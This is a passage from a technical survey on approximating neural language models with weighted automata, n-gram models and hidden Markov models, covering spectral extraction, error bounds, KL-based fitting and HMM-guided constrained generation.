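This source continues after each token with probability 0.5 in half of its texts and 0.9 in the other half. The infinite matrix has rank 2, so two beginnings and two endings are enough.

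| Beginning | Empty ending | Ending a |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| a | 0.17 | 0.103 |

The matrix H(a) adds only one new number, 0.0677, the probability of "aaa". From these four probabilities, step 4 recovers both rates, 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability of every longer text.

### Cutting the example to one state

The singular values of the infinite matrix are about 0.505 and 0.092. Keeping only the larger one gives a one-state WFA that assigns the text of n tokens a probability of about 0.277 × 0.666ⁿ.

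| Length | Source | One-state WFA | WFA ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.277 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.123 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.0373 | 0.0363 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.0177 | 0.0048 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.0061 | 0.00008 | 0.013 |
| 20 or more | 0.0608 | 0.00024 | 0.004 |

The WFA's probabilities are within about 20% of the source's for texts of up to 5 tokens, but it gives texts of 20 or more tokens only about 1/250 of their true probability. The error is largest for long texts because each has a small probability and so contributes little to the matrix, even though together they make up 6% of the source's output.

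The size of the table also affects how strong the weaker pattern appears. In the two-by-two table, the singular values are 0.398 and 0.005, so the weaker pattern is 1.3% as strong as the other, compared with 18% in the infinite matrix. A builder who looked only at the small table would probably dismiss the weaker pattern as noise.

The probabilities of the one-state WFA add up to 0.83, so it does not define a probability distribution. Dividing them by 0.83 makes them add up to 1 and gives a machine that writes another *a* with probability 0.666. Its texts average two tokens, compared with five for the source. A one-state machine that continues with probability 5/6 does much better. Its texts have the right average length, it gives texts of 20 or more tokens 43% of their true probability, and its log-loss on the source's texts is 0.61 bits per text lower than the rescaled machine's.

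Changing the table entries also helps. If each cell holds the probability that a text begins with the joined string, rather than the probability that the joined string is the whole text, the same cut gives texts of 20 or more tokens about half their true probability, and texts of 50 or more tokens about a thirteenth.

A reduced automaton with more than one state can give some strings negative weights. The strongest pattern in a table of probabilities has no negative entries, but the weaker patterns generally have both positive and negative entries, because they correct the strongest one upwards in some cells and downwards in others. If the builder keeps some corrections and drops others, the sum can fall below zero.

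An automaton whose weights are all non-negative is easy to convert into a probabilistic one. In *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, Agarwal and Thakkar (2026) calculate d(q), the total weight of all ways to finish a string from state q. They multiply each transition from q to q′ by d(q′)/d(q), divide the final weight of q by d(q), and rescale the initial weights. The weights leaving each state, including the weight of stopping, then sum to 1, and each string's share of the total weight is unchanged.

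Negative weights rule out this kind of guarantee. Agarwal and Thakkar give the example of a single state with a loop of weight 2 and a final weight of −1. The two weights sum to 1, as they should, but the machine gives "a" the weight −2 and "aa" the weight −4, and the total over all strings diverges.

### Results on recurrent networks

Ayache and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 48 synthetic languages from the PAutomaC competition, generated by machines with 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 tokens. They extracted WFAs with 1 to 100 states and concluded that the WFAs were close to the networks on all but two languages. Their main evidence is a ratio of perplexities, which is 1 when the network and the WFA predict the test strings equally well. The table shows some of their results, with NDCG (the ranking measure from the section on loss) calculated over the five most likely tokens.

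| Problem | States | Perplexity ratio | Strings with negative weight | Best NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.368 | 24.6% | 0.792 |
| 21 | 12 | 1.047 | 37.1% | 0.542 |
| 34 | 96 | 0.999 | 41.0% | 0.574 |
| 35 | 84 | 0.933 | 37.3% | 0.444 |

On problem 34, the perplexity ratio is almost perfect, although the WFA gives 41% of the test strings a negative weight and often predicts the wrong token. Two features of the measure explain this. It uses the probabilities of the machine that generated the data, so a ratio of 1 means that the network and the WFA are equally good models of the language, even if they disagree with each other. It also multiplies each string's log-loss by the string's probability, so rare strings hardly affect the ratio.

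Ayache and colleagues replaced each negative weight with 10⁻³⁰ before taking logarithms, and argue that a good perplexity shows that the affected strings must be extremely unlikely. Each string may be unlikely on its own, but in an ordinary sample of text the replacement would greatly increase the log-loss, adding 66 bits for a string with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

NDCG compares the WFA's predictions directly with the network's. It was above 0.9 on about 60% of the languages and below 0.8 on about a quarter. These figures are somewhat inflated because Ayache and colleagues chose the number of states and the table size separately for each measure, using scores on the test strings.

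Adding states did not always reduce the number of negative weights. On data on truck fuel consumption, the share of strings with a negative weight rose with the number of states to over 40%, while the perplexity stayed close to the best possible value. On English verbs spelled letter by letter, raising the number of beginnings and endings from 400 to 800 clearly improved the NDCG. In *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach*, Eyraud and Ayache (2020) again judged that the method gave good approximations, this time on 62 synthetic and real data sets.

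*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) lets the algorithm choose which strings to put in the table. The method follows L*, the query algorithm from the previous section, but a new context needs no new state if its row is a weighted sum of existing rows. A network's outputs are never exact sums, so the program ignores singular values below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the program can ignore the counterexamples it finds, so it lowers the threshold whenever the same counterexample appears again. To find counterexamples, it learns a function from the network's hidden vector to the WFA's vector of weights, and uses it to track which parts of the WFA's state space it has already explored.

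The networks in this study had learned random WFAs with 10 to 20 states and returned a single number between 0 and 1 for each string. When the training strings were uniformly random, the mean squared error was 0.00044, so a typical error was about 0.02. The extracted WFAs often had more states than the originals. In the setting with 15 tokens, they averaged 38 states instead of 20. They ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor.

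Okudono and colleagues also extracted WFAs from a network that scores strings of brackets by their nesting depth, a task that no WFA can do exactly. With one search setting, the extracted WFA handled brackets nested to depth one, and a more thorough search reached depth two. As in the example with long texts, the extraction preserved the network's behaviour on simple strings but not on more deeply nested ones.

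*Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2019) shows that WFAs with n states compute the same functions as linear second-order recurrent networks with n hidden units. In these networks, the new hidden vector depends on products of the entries of the old hidden vector and the token vector, with no non-linear function applied afterwards. A WFA can therefore copy such a network without loss, but spectral extraction from an ordinary network replaces its non-linear updates with linear ones. In the paper's simulations on small artificial tasks, further training with gradient descent could significantly improve the extracted model.

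### The best possible cut

The truncated matrix is as close to the original as any matrix of its rank can be in the spectral norm, which measures the distance between two matrices by the largest singular value of their difference. In the example, this distance is 0.092, the singular value that the builder dropped.

But the truncated matrix is usually not a Hankel matrix, so no WFA has exactly those entries. In a Hankel matrix, every cell for the same string must hold the same number. After the cut in the example, the cell for the empty beginning and the ending "aa" holds 0.112, while the cell for the beginning "a" and the ending "a" holds 0.103. The WFA from step 4 gives "aa" a probability of 0.123, and its Hankel matrix is a distance of 0.135 from the source's.

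Balle, Lacroce and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata*, show how to close this gap when the vocabulary has only one token. They use a 1971 theorem by Adamyan, Arov and Krein, which says that some Hankel matrix of the lower rank achieves the same minimum distance as the truncated matrix. To find it, they turn the probabilities into the coefficients of a function of a complex number z:

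φ(z) = f(0)/z + f(1)/z² + f(2)/z³ + …

For the example, this sum equals 0.25/(z − 0.5) + 0.05/(z − 0.9). The function has two poles (points where it becomes infinite), at 0.5 and 0.9, one for each state. A smaller automaton corresponds to a function with fewer poles. Balle and colleagues use the singular vectors of the strongest dropped pattern to construct a function whose difference from φ has the same size everywhere on the circle |z| = 1. The part of the constructed function with poles inside the circle gives the optimal WFA.

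For the example, the construction gives one pole at 0.739 and a WFA with probabilities of about 0.229 × 0.739ⁿ. Its distance from the source is 0.092, which matches the theorem. Texts of 20 or more tokens now get about 1/29 of their true probability instead of 1/250, but the probability of the empty text is less accurate, at 0.229 instead of 0.3. The probabilities add up to 0.88.

The first column of a Hankel matrix lists each string's probability once, so the squared errors over all strings add up to at most the square of the spectral-norm distance between the two Hankel matrices. This limits the absolute error on every string, but an optimal WFA can still have an infinite KL divergence. In an example from Balle and colleagues, a text of n tokens has probability 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ if n is even and 0 if n is odd. The optimal one-state WFA gives the empty text a weight of 0.8 and every other text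 0, although a quarter of the source's texts are not empty.

*Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the unique optimum. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) extends the approach to neural language models, also limited to a vocabulary of one token. With only one token, texts can differ only in length, so neither result applies directly to real text.

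Larger vocabularies are harder because token order matters. With one token, a string is determined by its length, and joining two strings adds their lengths, so the probabilities can serve as coefficients of powers of z. But "ab" and "ba" are different strings of the same length, so a vocabulary of two or more tokens needs several variables in place of z, and their order in a product must matter. Lacroce and colleagues show that a version of the theorem for such variables applies to WFAs, so an optimal approximation exists. However, its proof does not show how to construct one, and they leave that problem open. For real vocabularies, builders therefore use the truncated decomposition without knowing how far the result is from the best WFA of the same size.

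### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a transformer with one attention layer into a recurrent network, then converting that network into a WFA by spectral extraction. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. At position n, it returns a weighted average of the values v₁, …, vₙ. The weight of vᵢ is proportional to exp(qₙ · kᵢ), where qₙ is the query at position n and kᵢ is the key at position i.

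A recurrent network can calculate this average one token at a time. It keeps the logarithm G of the total weight so far and the average F of the values so far. At token i, it updates them as follows:

Gᵢ = log(exp(Gᵢ₋₁) + exp(qₙ · kᵢ))

Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ + exp(qₙ · kᵢ − Gᵢ) × (vᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁)

After the last token, F is the output of the attention layer. (The paper then divides F by the total weight. This would normalise it twice, since the update already produces an average, but the theorem holds without the extra division.)

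Every step of this recurrence uses qₙ, the query of the final token, so the recurrence does not read text from left to right as an automaton does. In "the cat sat", the weight of "the" depends on the query for "sat", so that query is needed before the first word can be processed. If another word follows, all the weights change and the calculation has to start again.

In a single layer without position information, the query depends only on the token, so a network can solve the problem by running one copy of the recurrence for each token in the vocabulary and using the copy that matches the last token. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the state would contain about 38 million numbers. This does not work for a second layer, because the query there depends on the whole text so far and no fixed list of copies covers every case.

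The final WFA reads from left to right, because spectral extraction uses only the transformer's outputs on whole strings. The extraction doesn't use the recurrence, so one could leave out the recurrent network and query the transformer directly. The recurrence therefore doesn't reduce the computation needed for extraction.

### The size of the matrix

Agarwal and colleagues use every string of up to θ tokens as both a beginning and an ending. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the matrix has about V^(2θ) entries.

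| θ | Entries with 2 tokens | Entries with 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 49 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 3,969 | 9.8 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 9.5 × 10⁹³ |

Step 2 of the extraction also needs a matrix of the same size for each token. With 50,000 tokens, these matrices have 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries in total, even for θ = 1. Because of this growth, Agarwal and colleagues did not try the method on a real transformer.

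Sampling the beginnings and endings makes the matrix much smaller, but a large vocabulary is still a problem. Some of the experiments by Ayache and colleagues used 800 of each. With that many, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would require about 32 billion string probabilities. A WFA with 100 states would then have 503 million transition weights, about two thirds as many as GPT-2 Large has parameters.

Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, show that the Hankel matrix of a WFA has additional structure. The probabilities of all strings of a given length can be written as a chain of small arrays, one for each position. If the matrix is available in this compressed form, extraction takes exponentially less computation than it would with the full matrix. But a transformer returns the probability of one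 string at a time, so the compressed form would first have to be estimated from a manageable number of queries, and a transformer's matrix may not be expressible with small arrays.

### What the error bounds guarantee

The theorem about the extracted WFA has three parts. According to the first, if H has rank r and the builder keeps r patterns, the WFA is exact for all strings of up to θ tokens. This needs the condition that Ayache and colleagues state, that the finite matrix has the same rank as the infinite one. Suppose a source writes zero, one, two or three a's with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. For θ = 1, the matrix is

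| Beginning | Empty ending | Ending a |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a | 0.25 | 0.125 |

H has rank 1, because its first row is twice its second, but the infinite matrix has rank 4. The extraction gives a one-state WFA that assigns "a" a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.25. The error comes from the probability of "aaa", which appears in H(a) but does not fit the pattern in H.

The second part covers approximate recovery. If the low-rank matrix is within η of H in the spectral norm, the error on each string of up to θ tokens is at most C × η, where C grows polynomially with θ, the vocabulary size and r. The paper gives no formula for C. C does not depend on the smallest singular value the builder keeps, even though step 4 divides by the singular values, which magnifies errors when one is small.

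The third part bounds the total error over all strings, measured as a sum of absolute differences. If the network itself is within ε of some target distribution, the WFA is within

ε + γ + 2δ,

where γ is the total difference between the WFA and the network on strings of up to θ tokens, and δ is the target's probability of longer strings. The term 2δ assumes that the WFA also gives longer strings a total weight of at most δ. Nothing in the extraction ensures this, and a WFA fitted to short strings can even have an infinite total.

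A small error on each string does not make γ small either, because the errors add up. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 10, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings. The bound on each string's error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁹ to guarantee a total error below 0.01.

For a single string, the bound is informative only if it is smaller than the string's probability. A model with a perplexity of 20 gives a typical 20-token text a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. A WFA could give all such texts a probability of zero, or give one of them a quadrillion times its true probability, and still satisfy an error bound of one in a billion.

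## Fitting probabilities to a fixed set of states

Spectral extraction finds the states and the weights together. Suresh and colleagues instead choose a topology first, meaning the states and transitions without their probabilities, and then find the probabilities that minimise the KL divergence from the source model. This separation also lets researchers measure how much of the loss comes from the topology and how much from the probabilities.

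The topology can come from any source, as long as each string follows a single path. For a voice assistant, someone might write out the phrases people use to set an alarm and take the probabilities of the hours from a general language model. For ordinary text, the usual choice is an n-gram topology built from a corpus.

### Why the best probabilities are expected counts

Suppose an automaton has one state for all contexts that end in "New". Of every four visits to this state, three occur in sentences about travel, where the source model gives "York" probability 0.8, and one occurs in other sentences, where it gives "York" 0.2. "York" is expected to follow 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 times in four visits, so the best probability to store is 2.6/4 = 0.65.

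The same rule holds for every state r and token x in a plain deterministic automaton. Let c(x, r) be the expected number of times per text that the source writes x while the automaton is in r, and let c(r) be the expected number of visits to r. Once the KL divergence is split into losses on single tokens, the only part that depends on the automaton's probabilities q is

−Σ_r Σ_x c(x, r) log q(x|r).

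For each state, this is c(r) times the cross-entropy between the ratios c(x, r)/c(r) and the stored probabilities q(x|r). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is q(x|r) = c(x, r)/c(r).

In the example, even 0.65 loses 0.21 bits per visit, because it is wrong for both kinds of sentence. Storing 0.5 instead would raise the loss to 0.28 bits. The loss of a whole automaton splits in the same way:

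total loss = loss with the best probabilities + Σ_r c(r) × KL(best, stored).

The first term is the topology loss, which the builder can reduce only by changing the states or transitions. The second is the fitting loss, which is zero if the builder knows the expected counts exactly.

### What back-off changes

In an n-gram automaton, the state for "in New" might list only "York" and "Jersey" and have a failure transition, or back-off, to the state for "New". If state r lists the words L and backs off to state s, the probability of an unlisted word x is

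q(x|r) = q(back-off|r) × q(x|s) / (1 − Σ_{y∈L} q(y|s)).

The division is necessary because the automaton never reads a listed word after backing off, so the remaining words in s have to share all the probability. Each probability stored in s therefore affects the predictions of every state that backs off to s, and simple expected counts no longer give the right probabilities. For example, when the automaton backs off from "in New" to "New", it cannot read "York" there, so these visits provide no evidence about how likely "York" should be in "New".

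The fitting problem still separates into one problem per state. For state s, the builder maximises

Σ_x C(x, s) log q(x|s) − Σ_r C(back-off, r) log(1 − Σ_{y∈L_r} q(y|s)).

Here C(x, s) is the expected number of times the automaton takes transition x out of s, including after backing off to s, and C(back-off, r) is the expected number of times it backs off from r to s. Both sums are concave, meaning that they curve downwards everywhere. The first sum alone would have a single peak, but subtracting the second adds upward curvature, so the whole expression is generally not concave.

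Suresh and colleagues solve it by repeatedly replacing the second sum with its tangent at the current estimate and maximising the resulting concave function. They prove that this converges to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. In a non-convex problem, such a point may not be the best solution.

Any stationary point of the objective is a global optimum, because the objective is concave after a change of variables. Write q(x|s) as exp(θ_x) divided by the sum of these terms over all transitions out of s. On a direct visit to s, all of these transitions are available. On a visit that arrives by back-off, only those not listed at the previous state are available. In both cases, the log-probability of a transition is θ_x minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(θ) over the available transitions. This is concave in θ, and therefore so is the objective.

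### Estimating the counts by sampling

If the source is also an automaton, a program can calculate the expected counts exactly by running the two machines in parallel. A neural network has too many contexts for this, so Suresh and colleagues sample texts from it and follow the automaton's path through each one. At every position, they add the network's whole next-token distribution to the counts, not just the sampled token.

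*Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (Chen, Suresh and colleagues, 2019) uses "New York" as an example. Each time "New" occurs in the sampled text, the algorithm adds the network's probability for "York" at that point to the count for "New York", whether or not "York" comes next. This helps most with rare words. A word with probability 0.001 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 visits to a state, but the algorithm adds its probability to the count on every visit. This takes little extra computation, since the network already computes the distribution to draw the next word.

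### The Broadcast News experiment

Suresh and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of English broadcast news, with 132 million words for training and 20 million for testing. The vocabulary was the roughly 32,000 words that occurred more than 50 times in the training text, and a single token stood for all other words. The source model was an LSTM with two layers of 1,024 units and a perplexity of 60.5 on the test text.

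The baseline was a trigram model trained directly on the news text with Katz smoothing, which slightly lowers observed counts to leave some probability for unseen continuations. After pruning, it stored probabilities for two million n-grams, each a word in a particular context. Its perplexity was 144.4.

Suresh and colleagues fitted the LSTM's probabilities to the baseline's topology and to a topology of the same size derived from text sampled from the LSTM. They compared the results with three earlier approaches. One trains an ordinary Katz model on sampled text, much as Deoras and colleagues did in 2011. The other two train neural networks for several context lengths. Arisoy and colleagues (2014) use these networks to build and prune an n-gram model one length at a time, while Adel and colleagues (2014) transfer the networks' probabilities to an existing n-gram topology. The methods that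 relied on sampled text used 32 million sentences.

| Automaton | News: perplexity | News: bits per word above the LSTM | Polish: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, topology from training text | 140.8 | 1.22 | 181.4 |
| Fitted, topology from LSTM text | 143.9 | 1.25 | 177.0 |
| Katz model of training text (baseline) | 144.4 | 1.26 | 185.5 |
| Adel and colleagues | 146.7 | 1.28 | 187.1 |
| Katz model of LSTM text | 151.8 | 1.33 | 189.3 |
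| Arisoy and colleagues | 159.6 | 1.40 | 197.8 |

The fitted automaton is the best of the six, but it closes only 3% of the gap between the baseline and the LSTM. The three earlier methods all do worse than the baseline, which doesn't use a neural network.

The last column shows the results of repeating the experiment on Polish proceedings of the European Parliament, with 13 million words of training text and a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. The ranking was the same except that the topology from the LSTM's text did better than the one from the training text. This may be because the Polish corpus is a tenth the size of the English one and so contains fewer useful n-grams.

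Fitting the probabilities improved on the Katz model of the LSTM's text even when the topology came from the same text. The gain was 0.08 bits per word for English and 0.10 for Polish.

### How much of the loss comes from the topology

To find out how much a better method of fitting could achieve, Suresh and colleagues kept the baseline's topology and fitted its probabilities to the test text itself. This gives the lowest perplexity that any probabilities on that topology can reach on that text, assuming the algorithm found the global optimum, which the concavity argument supports. They also tried a better topology, a trigram automaton with 11 million n-grams built from the test text, and fitted its probabilities to the LSTM as before.

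| Topology | Probabilities fitted to | Perplexity | Bits per word above the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2 million n-grams | LSTM | 140.8 | 1.22 |
| Baseline, 2 million n-grams | Test text | 121.1 | 1.00 |
| From test text, 11 million n-grams | LSTM | 81 | 0.42 |

The first gap, for example, is log₂(140.8/60.5) = 1.22.

About 1.00 of the 1.22 bits, or 82%, is therefore due to the topology. Better probabilities could save at most 0.22 bits, and probably less, because reaching 121.1 requires knowing the test text in advance. Changing the topology while still fitting to the LSTM saves 0.80 bits. (The test text is human writing, so these gaps measure fidelity only indirectly.)

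The figure of 81 is optimistic because nobody can know in advance which trigrams a text will contain. A topology of the same size built from other text would lack many of them and have to back off. The algorithm may lower the figure further because it divides a state's probability equally among its transitions if the sampled text never reaches that state. If such a state represents a pair of words that occurs once in the test text, it has only two transitions, one for the word that follows the pair there and one for back-off, so the correct word gets a probability of one half. Suresh and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

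Adding more trigrams would not remove the remaining 0.42 bits. An automaton that listed all 33 trillion possible trigrams would assign essentially the same fitted probabilities to those in the test text, so it would score about 81 or somewhat worse. To score better, the automaton would need states that record more than two words.

Fitting can improve results more when the alternative method is cruder. In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues converted a word trigram model into an automaton that predicts each character from the previous four. When they estimated its probabilities from a million sampled strings with standard smoothing, the log-loss was 2.36 bits per character. Fitting the same topology by KL divergence reduced it to 1.99 bits, slightly better than the 2.01 bits of the best character model trained directly on the corpus.

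### How loss grows as the automaton shrinks

The usual way to shrink an n-gram topology is entropy pruning, which Stolcke introduced for speech recognition in *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models*. For each n-gram, the method calculates how much the KL divergence from the full model would rise if the automaton had to back off to reach the n-gram's last word. It then deletes every n-gram for which this rise is below a threshold. Deleting "York" from the state "in New" barely raises the divergence if "York" is almost as likely after "New" alone, or if "in New" is rare.

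The pruning method considers each n-gram separately and ignores interactions between deletions. It also recalculates only the back-off weights, leaving the remaining stored probabilities unchanged. Suresh and colleagues therefore tested whether refitting all the probabilities would help. They pruned the two-million-n-gram baseline to four sizes and fitted each smaller topology to the original baseline. Because the source is the baseline rather than the LSTM, the bits in the table measure the additional loss from pruning.

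| N-grams | Perplexity, pruned only | Perplexity, pruned and refitted | Loss after refitting (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 144.4 | 144.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 million | 149.0 | 148.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 157.4 | 155.7 | 0.11 |
| 500,000 | 177.3 | 173.0 | 0.26 |
| 250,000 | 205.7 | 198.3 | 0.46 |

Each halving of the number of n-grams increases the loss by more than the one before. Going from two million n-grams to one million adds 0.11 bits, the next halving adds 0.15 and the last adds 0.20. Refitting recovers only 10% to 13% of the pruning loss at every size, so here too most of the loss comes from the topology.

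Stolcke obtained a similar curve with a larger model of broadcast news, which used up to three previous words and had 29.3 million n-grams. Cutting the model to 7.5 million n-grams raised the perplexity from 163.0 to 172.3, a loss of 0.08 bits per word, while the share of misrecognised words stayed at 32.6%. At 1.4 million n-grams, the loss was 0.31 bits and the share of misrecognised words rose to 33.9%. The 7.5-million version had the same perplexity as a complete trigram model with 26 million n-grams, so a few well-chosen long contexts can replace a much larger number of short ones.

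Phone keyboards have to use models small enough that a change in size still has a large effect on quality. Chen, Suresh and colleagues limit their models to 1.5 million n-grams and about ten megabytes because a key press should produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds.

Merging states can save a little more space. For a list of words spelled letter by letter, Suresh and colleagues started with an automaton of 820,000 transitions. Merging states that allowed the same endings with the same probabilities reduced this to 378,000. They then merged all states that allowed the same endings, regardless of probabilities, and refitted the probabilities. This left 283,000 transitions and raised the log-loss only from 1.557 to 1.560 bits per character. On the trigram topology, the same technique improved perplexity by only about 0.5% at an equal number of transitions.

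### Results with transformers

The LSTM in these experiments is far weaker than current language models. Later studies have turned transformers into n-gram models, but none appears to have used KL fitting or calculated similar bounds. *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models* (Krishnan, Alabi and Klakow, 2023) is the closest comparison. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on each of eight collections of text. They then generated a hundred times as much text from each model as it had been fine-tuned on, and trained a trigram model on the output.

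On broadcast news, the perplexity rose from 189.9 for GPT-2 to 369.9 for the trigram model, a loss of 0.96 bits per word. These perplexities are not comparable with those of Suresh and colleagues, because the training set had only 735,000 words. On air traffic control speech and on customer calls about films, restaurants, music and flights, the loss was between 0.91 and 1.61 bits. For calls about sports and food orders, the reported loss is below 0.1 bits, but the GPT-2 perplexities, 12.77 and 9.96, are identical to figures that the paper gives elsewhere for trigram models, so they may be copying errors. The other losses may be somewhat too high, because GPT-2 predicts pieces of words, and Krishnan and colleagues think their conversion to whole words makes its perplexity look too low.

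They also tried taking the probability of each n-gram directly from GPT-2, with back-off weights from a trigram model of the training text. This was worse on all eight collections, with a perplexity of 632.9 on broadcast news. They found that GPT-2 had overestimated the probabilities of shorter n-grams.

A quicker way to build a bigram table is to give a transformer each token in the vocabulary as its entire context and record its predictions for the next token. Stewart, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *The N-Grammys*, did this for Mistral 7B in under a minute. The table's first choice seldom matched the model's next token, but the model's token was often among the table's top few. This was enough to speed up text generation, because the model can check many guesses at once. The table's probabilities do not minimise KL divergence, however, because that requires averaging the model's predictions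 over all contexts that end in each token. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, derive bigrams and trigrams from the weights of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B without running the models on any text. They use these tables to inspect the models and state that the method does not aim to approximate the models in any strict sense.

The choice of token also affects the machine's states and transitions. Tarján, Szaszák and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Transformer based Data Augmentation with Subword Units*, generated a billion words of Hungarian with a GPT-2-style model and trained 4-gram models on them for a speech recogniser. Hungarian words have so many forms that the vocabulary grew to three million words. With the word-based model combined with a 4-gram model of real transcripts and limited to one gigabyte of memory, the recogniser got 20.0% of words wrong. Splitting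 the same text into word pieces, with a vocabulary of 40,000, reduced this to 19.6%.

A stronger source model will probably increase the loss. On the news text, a loss of 0.42 bits remained even when the topology contained every trigram in the test, because the LSTM used information from further back. Transformers make more use of distant context, which a trigram automaton cannot store no matter how well its probabilities are fitted. If a better source model has half the perplexity of the old one and the automaton's stays the same, the gap grows by one bit per word.

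## Training a hidden Markov model to imitate a large language model

Training determines what the states of a hidden Markov model (HMM) record, so they can record information from earlier in the text, whereas an n-gram automaton is limited to the last few tokens. To train an HMM to imitate a language model, a process called distillation, researchers sample text from the language model and look for the HMM probabilities that make this text most likely. This also minimises the KL divergence from the language model.

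Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, used this method to build GeLaTo, the first system that guides a language model with a distilled HMM. They sampled sequences of 32 tokens from GPT-2 Large and fitted an HMM with 4,096 states by expectation-maximisation. This algorithm uses the HMM's current probabilities to calculate how likely it is to be in each state at each position of the samples, then resets the probabilities in proportion to the resulting expected counts. They repeated both steps 40 times, with 200,000 new samples each time.

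Generating the training texts can take longer than training the HMM on them. Using a single graphics processor, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, generated ten million texts with GPT-2 Large in about 18 hours and trained an HMM of the same size on them in two hours.

### Calculating whether a word will appear

To steer a text towards a constraint, such as containing the word "lighthouse", these systems multiply the source model's probability for each candidate token by the HMM's probability that the text will meet the constraint if that token comes next. They then rescale the products to sum to 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that using the source model's own probability of meeting the constraint, instead of the HMM's, would give exactly the source model's distribution over texts that meet it.

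An example HMM has two states, Sea and Town. At each step it emits a token with the probabilities below, then stays in its state with probability 0.8 or switches with probability 0.2.

| State | "boat" | "street" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Town | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The backward calculation starts at the end of the text. Let Sₖ and Tₖ be the chances that "lighthouse" appears among the last k tokens if the machine is about to write the first of them from Sea or from Town. With no tokens left, both are 0. From Sea, the machine either writes the word immediately or writes something else and moves on:

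Sₖ = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.8 Sₖ₋₁ + 0.2 Tₖ₋₁)

Tₖ = 0.2 Sₖ₋₁ + 0.8 Tₖ₋₁

| Tokens left | From Sea | From Town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.098 |

The forward calculation works out which state the machine is probably in. Suppose the text will have four tokens and the machine starts in either state with equal probability. If the first token is "boat", Sea wrote it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and Town with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the belief in Sea is 0.75. After the possible switch, the belief is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The chance of "lighthouse" in the remaining three tokens is therefore

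0.65 × 0.416 + 0.35 × 0.098 ≈ 0.305.

If the first token is "street", the belief in Sea is 0.32 and the chance is 0.200. Suppose the source model gives "boat" probability 0.3 and "street" 0.7. Multiplying each probability by the chance for that token and rescaling gives 0.40 for "boat" and 0.60 for "street", so the system writes "boat" more often than the source model alone would.

If "lighthouse" has not appeared when one token is left, every other candidate has no chance of meeting the constraint, so the system must write "lighthouse". The text therefore meets the constraint even if the HMM imitates the source model badly. The backward table does not depend on the text so far, so a program can compute it once and reuse it at every step.

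GeLaTo's algorithm handles only required keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any constraint that a deterministic accept/reject automaton can express. In the paper's system, Ctrl-G, the backward table has an entry for every pair of an HMM state and a constraint state. The "lighthouse" constraint has two states, "not yet written" and "written". The example leaves out the second because the probability of meeting the constraint is always 1 once the word has been written.

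TRACE replaces the yes-or-no constraint with a score, such as how free a text is from toxic language. Each token has a weight between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. The backward calculation is the same, except that it multiplies each token's probability by its weight. The result is the exact expected score for text from the HMM, but only an approximation for text from the source model.

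### The cost of adding states

Ctrl-G uses 32,768 states, eight times as many as GeLaTo. This raises the information bound on what a state can carry from the past to the continuation from 12 bits to 15. An HMM has a transition probability for every pair of states, so the number of transition probabilities rises from 17 million to 1.07 billion. The HMM for TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, has about 2 billion parameters in total. Computing time grows with the square of the number of states, multiplied by the length of the text and the number of transitions in the constraint automaton.

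*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by restricting the form of the transition matrix. It arranges the h states in a √h-by-√h grid. The calculation mixes probabilities within each column and then within each row, so every state can still lead to every other. This takes 2√h small matrices with h entries each, or 2h^1.5 entries instead of h². For 16,384 states, that is 4.2 million entries instead of 268 million. On standard text benchmarks, these models performed as well as models with full matrices while using substantially less computation.

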